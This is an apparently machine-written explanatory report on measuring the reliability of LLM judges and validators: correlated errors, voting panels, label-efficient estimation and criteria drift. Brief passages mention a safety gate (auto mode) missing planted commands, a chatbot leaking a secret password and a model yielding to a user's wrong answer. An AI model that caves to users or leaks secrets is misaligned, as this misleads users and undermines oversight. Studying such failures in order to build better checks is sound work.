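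The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones still fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen also asked 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered each question correctly when given options, which let a weak model guess, but every model failed on 10 of the questions without them.

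### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

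Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had not copied from each other, and every shared fault the researchers found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Others missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes on them. Testing may also remove unusual faults and leave the common ones.

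If that explanation carries over to language models, some shared errors come from the task and would remain even between models with nothing in common. The experiment used only one small problem, though, and the two researchers concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than they would if their failures were independent, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and the researchers published a rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models make them cheap to write.

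### What a second validator adds

A retailer that cares most about missed errors might reject a draft whenever either of two validators objects. A wrong draft then goes out only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often that happens, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses:

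both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by luck, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. For the retailer's 50 wrong drafts, the formula gives:

| Validators | Miss rate of each | Correlation | Both miss | Wrong drafts sent (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | – | – | 10 |
| Two, independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 2 |
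| Two, same developer | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 5 |
| Two, different developers | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 4 |
| Two better ones, same developer | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% | 3 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They tested 15 models on true and false claims from five datasets, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its text. Despite the lower correlation, mixing families hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate went from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the activity and from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. If the model from the other family is less accurate, its additional errors can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

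Adding a second validator, even one from the same developer, halves the number of wrong drafts that go out in this example, but it also causes more false alarms. If the false alarms have the same correlation of 0.36, the pair would reject about 150 correct drafts, compared with 95 for one validator. Making the original validator's instructions stricter might have a similar effect for less money, so the retailer should compare the two options before paying for a second model.

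Validators that make independent mistakes also need to be accurate to be much help. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the correlation between the paid testers' misses and auto mode's was about 0.09, but adding the testers to the gate would barely have raised its catch rate because they refused so few commands.

Chen proves that correlations between pairs also can't determine how often every member of a larger panel fails at once. For example, suppose three validators each miss half of the wrong drafts, and any two of them both miss a quarter. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no draft that all three miss. A developer has to measure that rate directly on labelled examples, as the student-feedback study did.

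### When a panel is still worth having

Some evidence does favour panels. Kohli reports that Verga and others, who proposed panels of small, varied models in 2024, found that they did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli points out that this work compared the panel with the average judge, while the nine-model study compared its panel with the best judge.

Both findings can be true. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of MNLI items, which only matched its best member but beat the members' average of 67.5 percent. A developer with no labelled examples doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one. With enough labels to identify the best judge, using that judge alone would usually be cheaper and at least as accurate.

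The members also need to be about equally good. Chen formed every possible trio from a pool of 15 models and took majority votes on their answers. On a set of hard questions, the trio scored 10 points lower on average than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen instead chose models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. These experiments combined answers to questions rather than verdicts on another model's output, so the gains for validators may differ.

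Asking the same model again adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries from one judge's repeated verdicts. On a set of comparisons designed to be tricky, errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five.

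### Approval by k of n checkers

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose using repeated verdicts to decide whether to regenerate an output. A generator writes an output, and *n* copies of a checker each vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the output goes ahead. Otherwise, the generator writes a new one, and the process repeats until an output passes. The student-feedback veto works like the voting part of this scheme, with *n* = 14 and *k* = 11.

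If each checker approves an output with probability *a*, the chance that the output passes is:

*P*(*a*) = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *a*ⁱ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers from *n*. If a share *b* of the generator's outputs is bad, and checkers approve bad outputs at rate *a*ᵦ and good ones at rate *a*₉, the share of released outputs that are bad is:

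*b* × *P*(*a*ᵦ) / (*b* × *P*(*a*ᵦ) + (1 − *b*) × *P*(*a*₉))

The researchers tried this on a mathematics question that GPT-4o-mini usually answered correctly at first. When a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, the model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. Copies of the model acting as checkers approved 73 percent of right answers and 21 percent of wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6 percent of the released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of generating one unchecked answer. In a second test, a support chatbot revealed a secret password in 22 percent of its replies to a trick question, and six checkers cut this to 3.2 percent.

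Watts and Sokol say that both tests required four approvals. But with the rates they report, the formula predicts 15.5 percent wrong answers if three approvals are required and 3.7 percent if four are, so the tests may have required only three.

They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises, as long as the output with the highest approval rate is safe. With many checkers, the share that approve an output is close to its true approval rate, so a threshold just below the highest rate lets through the most-approved output and blocks nearly everything else.

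If checkers approve a bad output most often, the same process selects it. Suppose the retailer's checkers tend to overlook the restocking fee. They might approve a friendly but wrong promise of €120 in 95 percent of votes and a correct but less generous offer of €108 in 90 percent. With many checkers and a threshold of 93 percent, almost every €120 draft would pass and almost every €108 draft would fail. Condorcet's theorem has the same weakness, because extra votes remove random error but reinforce a mistake the voters share.

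The condition is also hard to confirm. Watts and Sokol estimate that the mathematics system could reach one failure in a trillion at about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But that estimate comes from at most 100 sampled responses to one question. A bad output that appears once in a million responses would almost certainly be missing from the sample, and the checkers might rate it highest. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that the condition holds when there are so many possible responses.

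### Which differences reduce shared errors

**Choosing validators from different developers** reduced shared errors only slightly in Kohli's panel. The error correlation was 0.44 for both the two OpenAI models and the two Meta models, and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered the effective votes to 1.93. Using different models still reduces shared errors much more than repeating one model. In Chen's test with matched accuracy, the error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model.

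**Different instructions** to the same models made almost no difference. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' output more random, the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text, the models shared fewer errors, but only because the verdicts were more accurate; the errors were at least as correlated as before.

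**Different information** can remove a cause of shared mistakes. The validators that judged claims without the source document did far better once they could see it, and voting could not have supplied a fact that none of them had. Two validators could also use separate evidence, such as the customer's messages for one and the payment system's log for the other, so that an error in one record would not mislead both. This follows from the theory of common causes, but none of these studies compared the error correlations of validators given different evidence.

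**A different method** helps most clearly where an exact checker exists. A line of code that calculates the refund will reject €120 even if every model overlooks the fee. A different procedure can also help when both checks use language models. OSVerify found the proof error after newer models had missed it. This is a single case, but it suggests that how a validator searches can matter more than which model it uses.

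Asking validators to judge both a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors without human labels. For example, Gorbett and colleagues pair a claim that 61 is less than 72 with a claim that it is greater. If two validators each accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

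People seem to err more independently of one another than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided. That estimate treats the human labelers as interchangeable and doesn't measure how much their mistakes overlap with the models'. Even so, one careful employee who reads a sample of the retailer's drafts is likely to add more than a ninth model with the same prompt, which would add about 0.04 of an effective vote.

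## How can a validator's reliability be measured from a few human labels?

An employee who reads and labels a sample of the retailer's drafts will catch some errors in that sample. The retailer can also use those labels to estimate how many errors the validator misses in the other drafts. Each label takes time, so the retailer needs to know which drafts to label and how precise an estimate a few hundred labels can give.

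### Drawing and labelling the sample

The retailer should draw its sample at random from all recent drafts, including those the validator accepted. Rejected drafts and customer complaints are easier to collect, but rejected drafts contain none of the errors the validator missed, and customers don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. The software can set aside one in every hundred drafts at random.

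Staff should then label each draft without seeing the validator's verdict. People tend to follow a suggestion, as the causal inference experts working with a coding agent did. An employee who sees that a draft has passed may read it less carefully and pass it too. Any error the validator missed in that draft then goes uncounted, which makes the catch rate look too high.

Careless labels can also make a validator look worse than it is. If staff mistakenly marked 1 percent of the retailer's 950 correct drafts as wrong, they would add about 10 false errors to the 50 real ones. The validator would accept about nine of those 10 drafts, so its measured catch rate would fall from 80 to about 69 percent. So few drafts are marked wrong that a second person can easily check them all, although qualified people will sometimes disagree about what the policy requires.

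### Two error rates, each with an interval

The retailer should estimate the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately and give each a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples. Its validator's catch rate of 80 percent has an interval from 67 to 89 percent, and the false alarm rate of 10 percent has one from 8 to 12 percent. The interval for the catch rate is much wider because that rate is calculated from only the 50 wrong drafts among the 1,000.

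The intervals are even wider for a single type of error. If 10 of the 50 wrong drafts made an unsupported promise and the validator caught six of them, its true catch rate for these promises could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. Even a validator that missed none of 30 errors could have a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent.

Separate figures are still useful, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathetic communication in which chance-corrected agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents an estimation method, one version of which lets a judge's error rates differ between kinds of output.

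### From the rejection rate to the share of bad outputs

A developer may also want to know what share of the generator's outputs is bad. The validator's rejection rate is a poor estimate of this, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. The relationship that Jain and colleagues used to correct the student-feedback validators can be written for rejections, with *R* for the rejection rate, *b* for the share of bad outputs, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

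*R* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

The first term is the bad outputs it catches, and the second is the good ones it wrongly rejects. Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *R* − *f* = *b* × (*c* − *f*), so:

*b* = (*R* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

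The typical student-feedback validator has a catch rate of 25 percent and a false alarm rate of 4 percent. If it rejects 5.575 percent of outputs, the corrected share of bad outputs is (0.05575 − 0.04) / (0.25 − 0.04), or 7.5 percent. The raw rejection rate is too low in this case, but it can also be too high, as with the retailer's validator, which rejects 13.5 percent of drafts when only 5 percent are wrong.

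Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90 percent of good answers and caught 70 percent of bad ones. They gave it 1,000 answers to judge and used 200 human labels to estimate its error rates. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. Intervals based on the corrected score contained it about 95 percent of the time.

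### Small errors become large ones

The correction divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate, known as Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.21, so dividing by it makes any error in the numerator almost five times as large. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J and its interval before relying on any corrected score.

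Suppose the developer estimated the 25 percent catch rate from 40 bad outputs, of which the validator caught 10. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically differs from the true value, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), or nearly 7 percentage points. The corrected share of bad outputs is 5.6 percent if the true catch rate is 32 percent, and about 11 percent if it is 18 percent. The true catch rate will fall outside the range of 18 to 32 percent about a third of the time.

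Finding those 40 bad outputs takes about 530 random labels when 7.5 percent of outputs are bad. The other 490 labels give the false alarm rate a standard error of only 0.9 points, but this error distorts the corrected share just as much. The corrected share becomes 3.4 percent if the false alarm rate is 0.9 points higher, and 11.3 percent if it is 0.9 points lower.

Lee and colleagues combine all these sources of error in one formula. With *n* verdicts, *m*ᵦ labelled bad outputs and *m*₉ labelled good ones, the standard error of the corrected share is:

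√( *R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *b*² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*ᵦ + (1 − *b*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₉ ) / (*c* − *f*)

With 530 random labels and a very large number of verdicts, this comes to 4.6 points. But the developer could ignore the validator and count the bad outputs among the 530 labeled ones. That also gives 7.5 percent, with a standard error of only 1.1 points.

The correction is therefore worse than a plain count unless the validator is accurate and bad outputs are fairly common. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a validator correctly judges 90 percent of good outputs and 90 percent of bad ones, the correction beats the plain count only when between 17 and 83 percent of outputs are bad. At 95 percent accuracy, the range widens to between 6 and 94 percent, which still excludes the retailer's 5 percent. The researchers also tested seven judges on people's votes about chatbot answers. None was accurate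 enough for the correction to beat a count of the same number of votes, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Looking for failures on purpose

A random sample contains mostly good outputs. A developer can find more bad ones by labelling a larger share of the outputs that look suspicious, such as those the validator rejected. The developer then weights the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

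For example, suppose the validator with the 25 percent catch rate has checked 20,000 outputs and rejected 1,115. The developer has time for 530 labels and divides them almost equally between rejected and accepted outputs, choosing at random within each group. A typical result would be:

| | Outputs | Labelled | Found bad | Outputs per label | Estimated bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,115 | 250 | 84 | 4.46 | 375 |
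| Accepted | 18,885 | 280 | 17 | 67.4 | 1,146 |
| Total | 20,000 | 530 | 101 | – | 1,521 |

The sample contains 101 bad outputs instead of about 40. The validator had rejected 84 of them, so without weighting its catch rate would appear to be 83 percent. But each label on an accepted output stands for about 67 outputs, and each label on a rejected one stands for 4.46. With these weights, the validator caught 375 of about 1,521 bad outputs, or 25 percent, and 7.6 percent of all outputs are bad.

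Oversampling reduces the standard error of the catch rate from nearly 7 points to about 5. The improvement is modest because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 17 missed errors, each of which has a large weight. This split also estimates the overall share of bad outputs a little less precisely than a random sample of the same size would. The developer could find missed errors with fewer labels by oversampling accepted outputs that a customer complained about or a second validator rejected. Every output must still have some known chance of selection, or the weights can't be calculated.

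When only the two error rates matter, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 outputs labelled good and 10 labelled bad, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

Published agreement figures may need the same reweighting. For example, the 93.3 percent agreement on the healthcare benchmark HealthAdminBench was measured on equal numbers of passed and failed attempts, so agreement across the whole benchmark could be higher or lower.

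### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines the validator's verdicts on every output with human labels on a few. It subtracts the human rejection rate from the validator's on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the validator's rejection rate on the rest. In the retailer's sample, the validator rejects 13.5 percent of drafts and the staff reject 5 percent, a difference of 8.5 points. If the validator then rejects 13.2 percent of the next 100,000 drafts, an estimated 4.7 percent of them are wrong (13.2 − 8.5).

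This method doesn't need separate estimates of the catch rate and false alarm rate. It is right on average however poor the validator is, as long as the labelled drafts are a random sample from the same population. But it can be less precise than counting the staff's labels alone. Here its standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 0.7, because the validator and the staff disagree on 105 drafts while only 50 drafts are wrong.

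A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving less weight to a weak validator's verdicts:

estimate = human rejection rate + *λ* × (validator's rate on unlabelled outputs − validator's rate on labelled outputs)

The weight *λ* is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the retailer it is about 0.28, so the estimate is 5 + 0.28 × (13.2 − 13.5), or 4.9 percent, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. With this weight, the method is at least as precise as counting the labels alone.

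Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, when both methods use the same random sample. They also compared the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models, and a random tenth of the votes were treated as known. The 90 percent intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula.

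Counting only the 41 to 49 known votes would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added almost nothing, even for the narrower intervals. Both judges predicted these votes poorly, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46.

A more accurate validator changes the picture. If a validator had the error rates that Claude Haiku 5.5 showed on hardware designs, and 7.5 percent of outputs were bad, then 530 random labels and a very large number of verdicts would give these standard errors for the share of bad outputs:

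| Method | Weak validator (25% catch rate, 4% false alarms) | Accurate validator (96.5% catch rate, 1.8% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.14 points | 1.14 points |
| Correction formula | 4.60 points | 0.63 points |
| PPI++ | 1.11 points | 0.55 points |

Kim turns the combined approach into a plan that a developer can make before labelling anything. First, a model rates all *N* outputs. Then people label some of them, each chosen with a probability the developer has set. The estimate starts with the human ratings predicted from the model's ratings. For each labelled output, it then adds the difference between the actual and predicted human rating, divided by that output's probability of selection. Because the developer knows these probabilities, the estimate stays valid even if the predictions are bad.

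Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human labels needed, *n*. If a study using only people would need *n*\* labels, and *ρ*² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions, then:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *ρ*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *ρ*²)

In Kim's example, *ρ*² is 0.7, and a study that would need 200 human labels without model ratings needs only 65 with 2,000 of them. More model ratings can't reduce the number of human labels needed below *n*\* × (1 − *ρ*²), which is 60 here. For the retailer's validator, *ρ*² is only about 0.20, so the same study would still need 163 human labels with 2,000 model ratings, and at least 160 with any number of ratings.

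Developers can save more by collecting fewer human labels where the model predicts them well. Kim considers two types of output, 500 of each, with *ρ*² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The best plan uses 33 labels on the first type and 61 on the second. But in Kim's comparisons, uneven labelling saved at most 12.9 percent over treating both types alike, and the developer needs a pilot study to estimate *ρ*².

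Some developers only need to know whether the share of bad outputs is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test for this that estimates the judge's error rates from labelled outputs, then accounts for them when testing the judge's verdicts on a large unlabelled set. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results don't influence what people label next. A developer who uses results so far to choose which outputs to label next needs one of the newer methods that allow for this.

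### Why the labels can't be cut by more than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, these methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

The theorem applies to pass-or-fail labels and verdicts, and to judges that are right at least half the time. It assumes that people label a random sample and that the method gives the right answer on average, whatever the judge's pattern of errors. The method may use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the outputs.

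To prove this, Dorner and colleagues first show that no such method can beat the tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) labels. They then show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right.

High agreement doesn't guarantee useful verdicts. The retailer's staff judge only 5 percent of drafts wrong, so a validator that passed every draft would agree with them 95 percent of the time. A validator that agrees with them less than 95 percent of the time makes more mistakes than there are wrong drafts. Estimating how those mistakes distort its rejection rate can take nearly as many labels as counting the wrong drafts directly.

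The most useful validator that the theorem allows for the retailer would reject all 50 wrong drafts and 50 of the correct ones. It would agree with the staff on 950 of 1,000 drafts, exactly as often as the generator is right. The retailer could trust every pass, but only half of the rejections would be justified, and only human labels could show that proportion. In this case *ρ*² is 0.47, and each human label is as informative as 1.9 labels would be without the validator.

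Real validators often fall well short of this limit. The retailer's validator agrees with the staff on 89.5 percent of drafts, which is below the generator's 95 percent accuracy, so the theorem applies. With the validator's verdicts, each human label is as informative as 1.25 labels used alone. For the typical student-feedback validator, the figure is 1.06.

Dorner and colleagues found similar results on two benchmarks, using models that are now old. Verdicts more than doubled the value of a human label only when the best models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts sometimes nearly doubled a label's value but never reached double. It helped to use the judge's estimated probability that an answer was right instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, but this still did not double a label's value when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

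The limit is higher when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a validator makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the generator, adding its verdicts can make each human label worth up to 2/*ε* labels. With Claude Haiku 5.5's rates on hardware designs, and 7.5 percent of outputs bad, the validator would make about a quarter as many mistakes as the generator. Its verdicts would make each label worth 4.3, against a limit of 7.8. Dorner and colleagues note that a weaker judge may be better than the model on some types of question, where it could save more labels, though they rarely found this in practice.

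The theorem is about estimating a generator's average quality. It doesn't limit how many bad outputs a gate can stop.

### What to measure again after a change

Old labels can still be useful when only the base rate changes. Suppose the share of the retailer's drafts that are wrong rises from 5 to 10 percent during the holidays, while the validator still catches 80 percent of them and rejects 10 percent of correct drafts. It would then reject 17 percent of all drafts. The correction formula would give the right error rate, (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10 percent. Basic prediction-powered inference with the old labels would give 8.5 percent, and PPI++ only about 6 percent, because it relies more on the error rate in the old human labels. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula, despite its wider intervals, because it remains valid when the base rate changes.

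But the formula fails if the validator's error rates change, which can happen when a developer replaces the generator. A new generator might make subtler mistakes, which the validator catches 15 percent of the time instead of 25. If 7.5 percent of outputs were still bad and the false alarm rate stayed at 4 percent, the validator would reject 4.8 percent of outputs. Using the old error rates, the developer would calculate that 3.9 percent were bad and wrongly conclude that the new generator had almost halved the share of bad outputs.

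Fiedler found large differences of this kind when two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the other judge showed a similar gap. The gaps were much smaller on mathematics questions. In biology, one comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each generator, although this needs more labels than sharing one estimate between them.

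Replacing the validator also requires measuring reliability again, even if the replacement is a newer model. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges on three sets of paired answers. Moving up one size or release brought a statistically significant gain in only two of 18 comparisons, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 scored 76.9 percent and the smallest 77.9 percent. Small gains may have gone undetected, but a developer can't assume that an upgrade has helped.

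The best judge also differed across datasets. Stronger judges were less affected by answer order, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the answers.

The software around a model can change the measurement too. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Nobody had logged how often this happened, so the researchers can't say how much of the gain came from the debate. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) say they have a new judge whenever the model, instructions, output settings or the software that reads the verdict changes.

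If the generator and its workload haven't changed, the retailer can test a new validator without new labels by running it on the drafts its staff have already labelled and looking at those where the two validators differ. Suppose the old validator caught 40 of the 50 wrong drafts and the new one catches 45, gaining seven that the old one missed but missing two that it caught. If the validators were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 18 percent of the time. The retailer should also keep some labelled drafts out of its prompt testing, because a prompt adjusted to fit particular drafts will score better on them than on new ones.

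### Two identical answers

A developer can also test a judge without human labels, for example by giving it two identical answers and asking which is better. The only right verdict is a tie, so any preference is an error. Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

Three judges first compared 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, and all three called every pair a tie. But Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 trials where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Its error rate over all 120 trials would be 67 percent, which would be misleading for a product that never sends blank answers to the judge. The 80 trials also repeated just two prompts, so they show only two distinct failures.

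Passing this test doesn't show that a judge is useful, since one that always declares a tie would pass. Usami and colleagues therefore tested two Qwen models on 102 further tasks, using both identical answers and pairs in which the benchmark marked one answer as better. Neither model ever preferred one of two identical answers. With neutral instructions, the models chose the better answer 82 and 87 percent of the time. With stricter instructions, the rates fell to 59 and 79 percent, and neither model met the researchers' standard for usefulness. Only the identical-answer part of this test can be run without the benchmark's labels.

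The retailer's gate checks one reply at a time, so it has no second answer to compare. The retailer can instead test it by making small changes to its instructions that don't alter their meaning. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to judges' prompts. They used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the quality of each answer from the effect of these changes. GPT-4o met their standard for consistency when rating news summaries for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but not for coherence.

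Choi and colleagues compare a judge with people only after it has passed this stage. Following the same order can save a developer labels, because a validator whose verdicts change with a typing error needs fixing before anyone spends days measuring its catch rate. But a validator that overlooks the restocking fee under every wording would still pass, and only someone who knows the right refund would notice the mistake.

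## How can a developer tell whether the validator applies the intended standard?

When someone notices that the validator has approved €120 instead of €108, the retailer still has to find out why. The validator may have misapplied a clear rule, or it may have correctly followed a rule that didn't match what the retailer meant.

If the validator had both the restocking fee and the order record in its prompt and still passed a full refund for the headphones, it misapplied the standard. Anthropic's auto mode made a similar mistake when it identified a dangerous action but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent.

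Suppose another customer opens the same headphones and finds that one side is silent. The generator offers a full refund of €120, and the validator rejects the draft because the policy deducts 10 percent from every opened item. That verdict follows the text, but whoever wrote the policy was thinking of customers who change their minds, and the retailer never meant to charge people for a defect.

To tell these failures apart, the retailer can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the verdict to read the policy and the case and say what the policy requires, even if the result seems unfair. If the colleague and the validator disagree, the validator has probably misread the policy. If they agree and the retailer still dislikes the result, the policy needs rewriting. A stronger model might fix a misreading, but it would only apply an unwanted rule more consistently.

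An unwanted rule can go unnoticed if the reference labels follow it too. If staff label drafts strictly by the written policy, they will reject the full refund for faulty headphones, just as the validator does, and the validator will seem accurate. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation template for people who use model judges, separates the concept a user wants to measure from the criteria that stand in for it. Here the concept might be whether a fair and competent employee would send the reply, and the criteria are the written rules. Anyone who proposes new criteria should explain how they validated them.

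### EvalGen

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied how developers arrive at such criteria. They built EvalGen, which extends an open-source prompt-testing program to help developers write checks and compare them with their own judgment.

The developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as a word limit or a required tone, and the developer edits, deletes or adds to them. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, which may be short programs or prompts for a validating model. EvalGen runs every candidate on all the outputs. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

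The grades determine which candidates survive. EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets every criterion, so any candidate that rejects it drops in the ranking. A thumbs-down is less informative because it doesn't identify the criterion that failed. EvalGen combines each candidate's catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, measured against the grades, into one score:

alignment = 2 × *c* × (1 − *f*) / (*c* + 1 − *f*)

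EvalGen scores each candidate check by the harmonic mean of the share of bad outputs it rejects and the share of good outputs it accepts. The score is low if either share is low, so a check that rejects everything scores zero. EvalGen keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each criterion, provided its false alarm rate is below a limit the developer can set. A report card then shows how well the chosen checks match the grades.

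Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automated system that also chooses the criteria. One task was to extract details from 84 transcripts of doctor–patient calls without revealing personal information, and the other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. The researchers graded every output and found 27 bad ones in the medical task and 49 in the product task.

| Task and system | Checks | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alignment |
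|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Medical, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Products, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66% |
| Products, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54% |

EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with fewer checks, although it used only 16 grades per task and SPADE had all the grades. SPADE added checks that the researchers didn't want, such as one for a neutral tone in the medical task. But the researchers both graded the outputs and chose EvalGen's criteria, so the criteria probably suited their grades. The results were also poor in absolute terms, as the medical checks missed 18 of 27 bad outputs and the product checks rejected about 20 of 51 good ones.

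### Criteria drift

Nine practitioners experienced in building language-model products then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied task was to identify up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence, and avoid extracting hashtags. Eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria. But when asked whether the finished checks matched their own grades, participants gave answers ranging from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

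The ratings were low mainly because participants were unsure of their own criteria. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out the criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether the ban on hashtags covered the name or only the symbol. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

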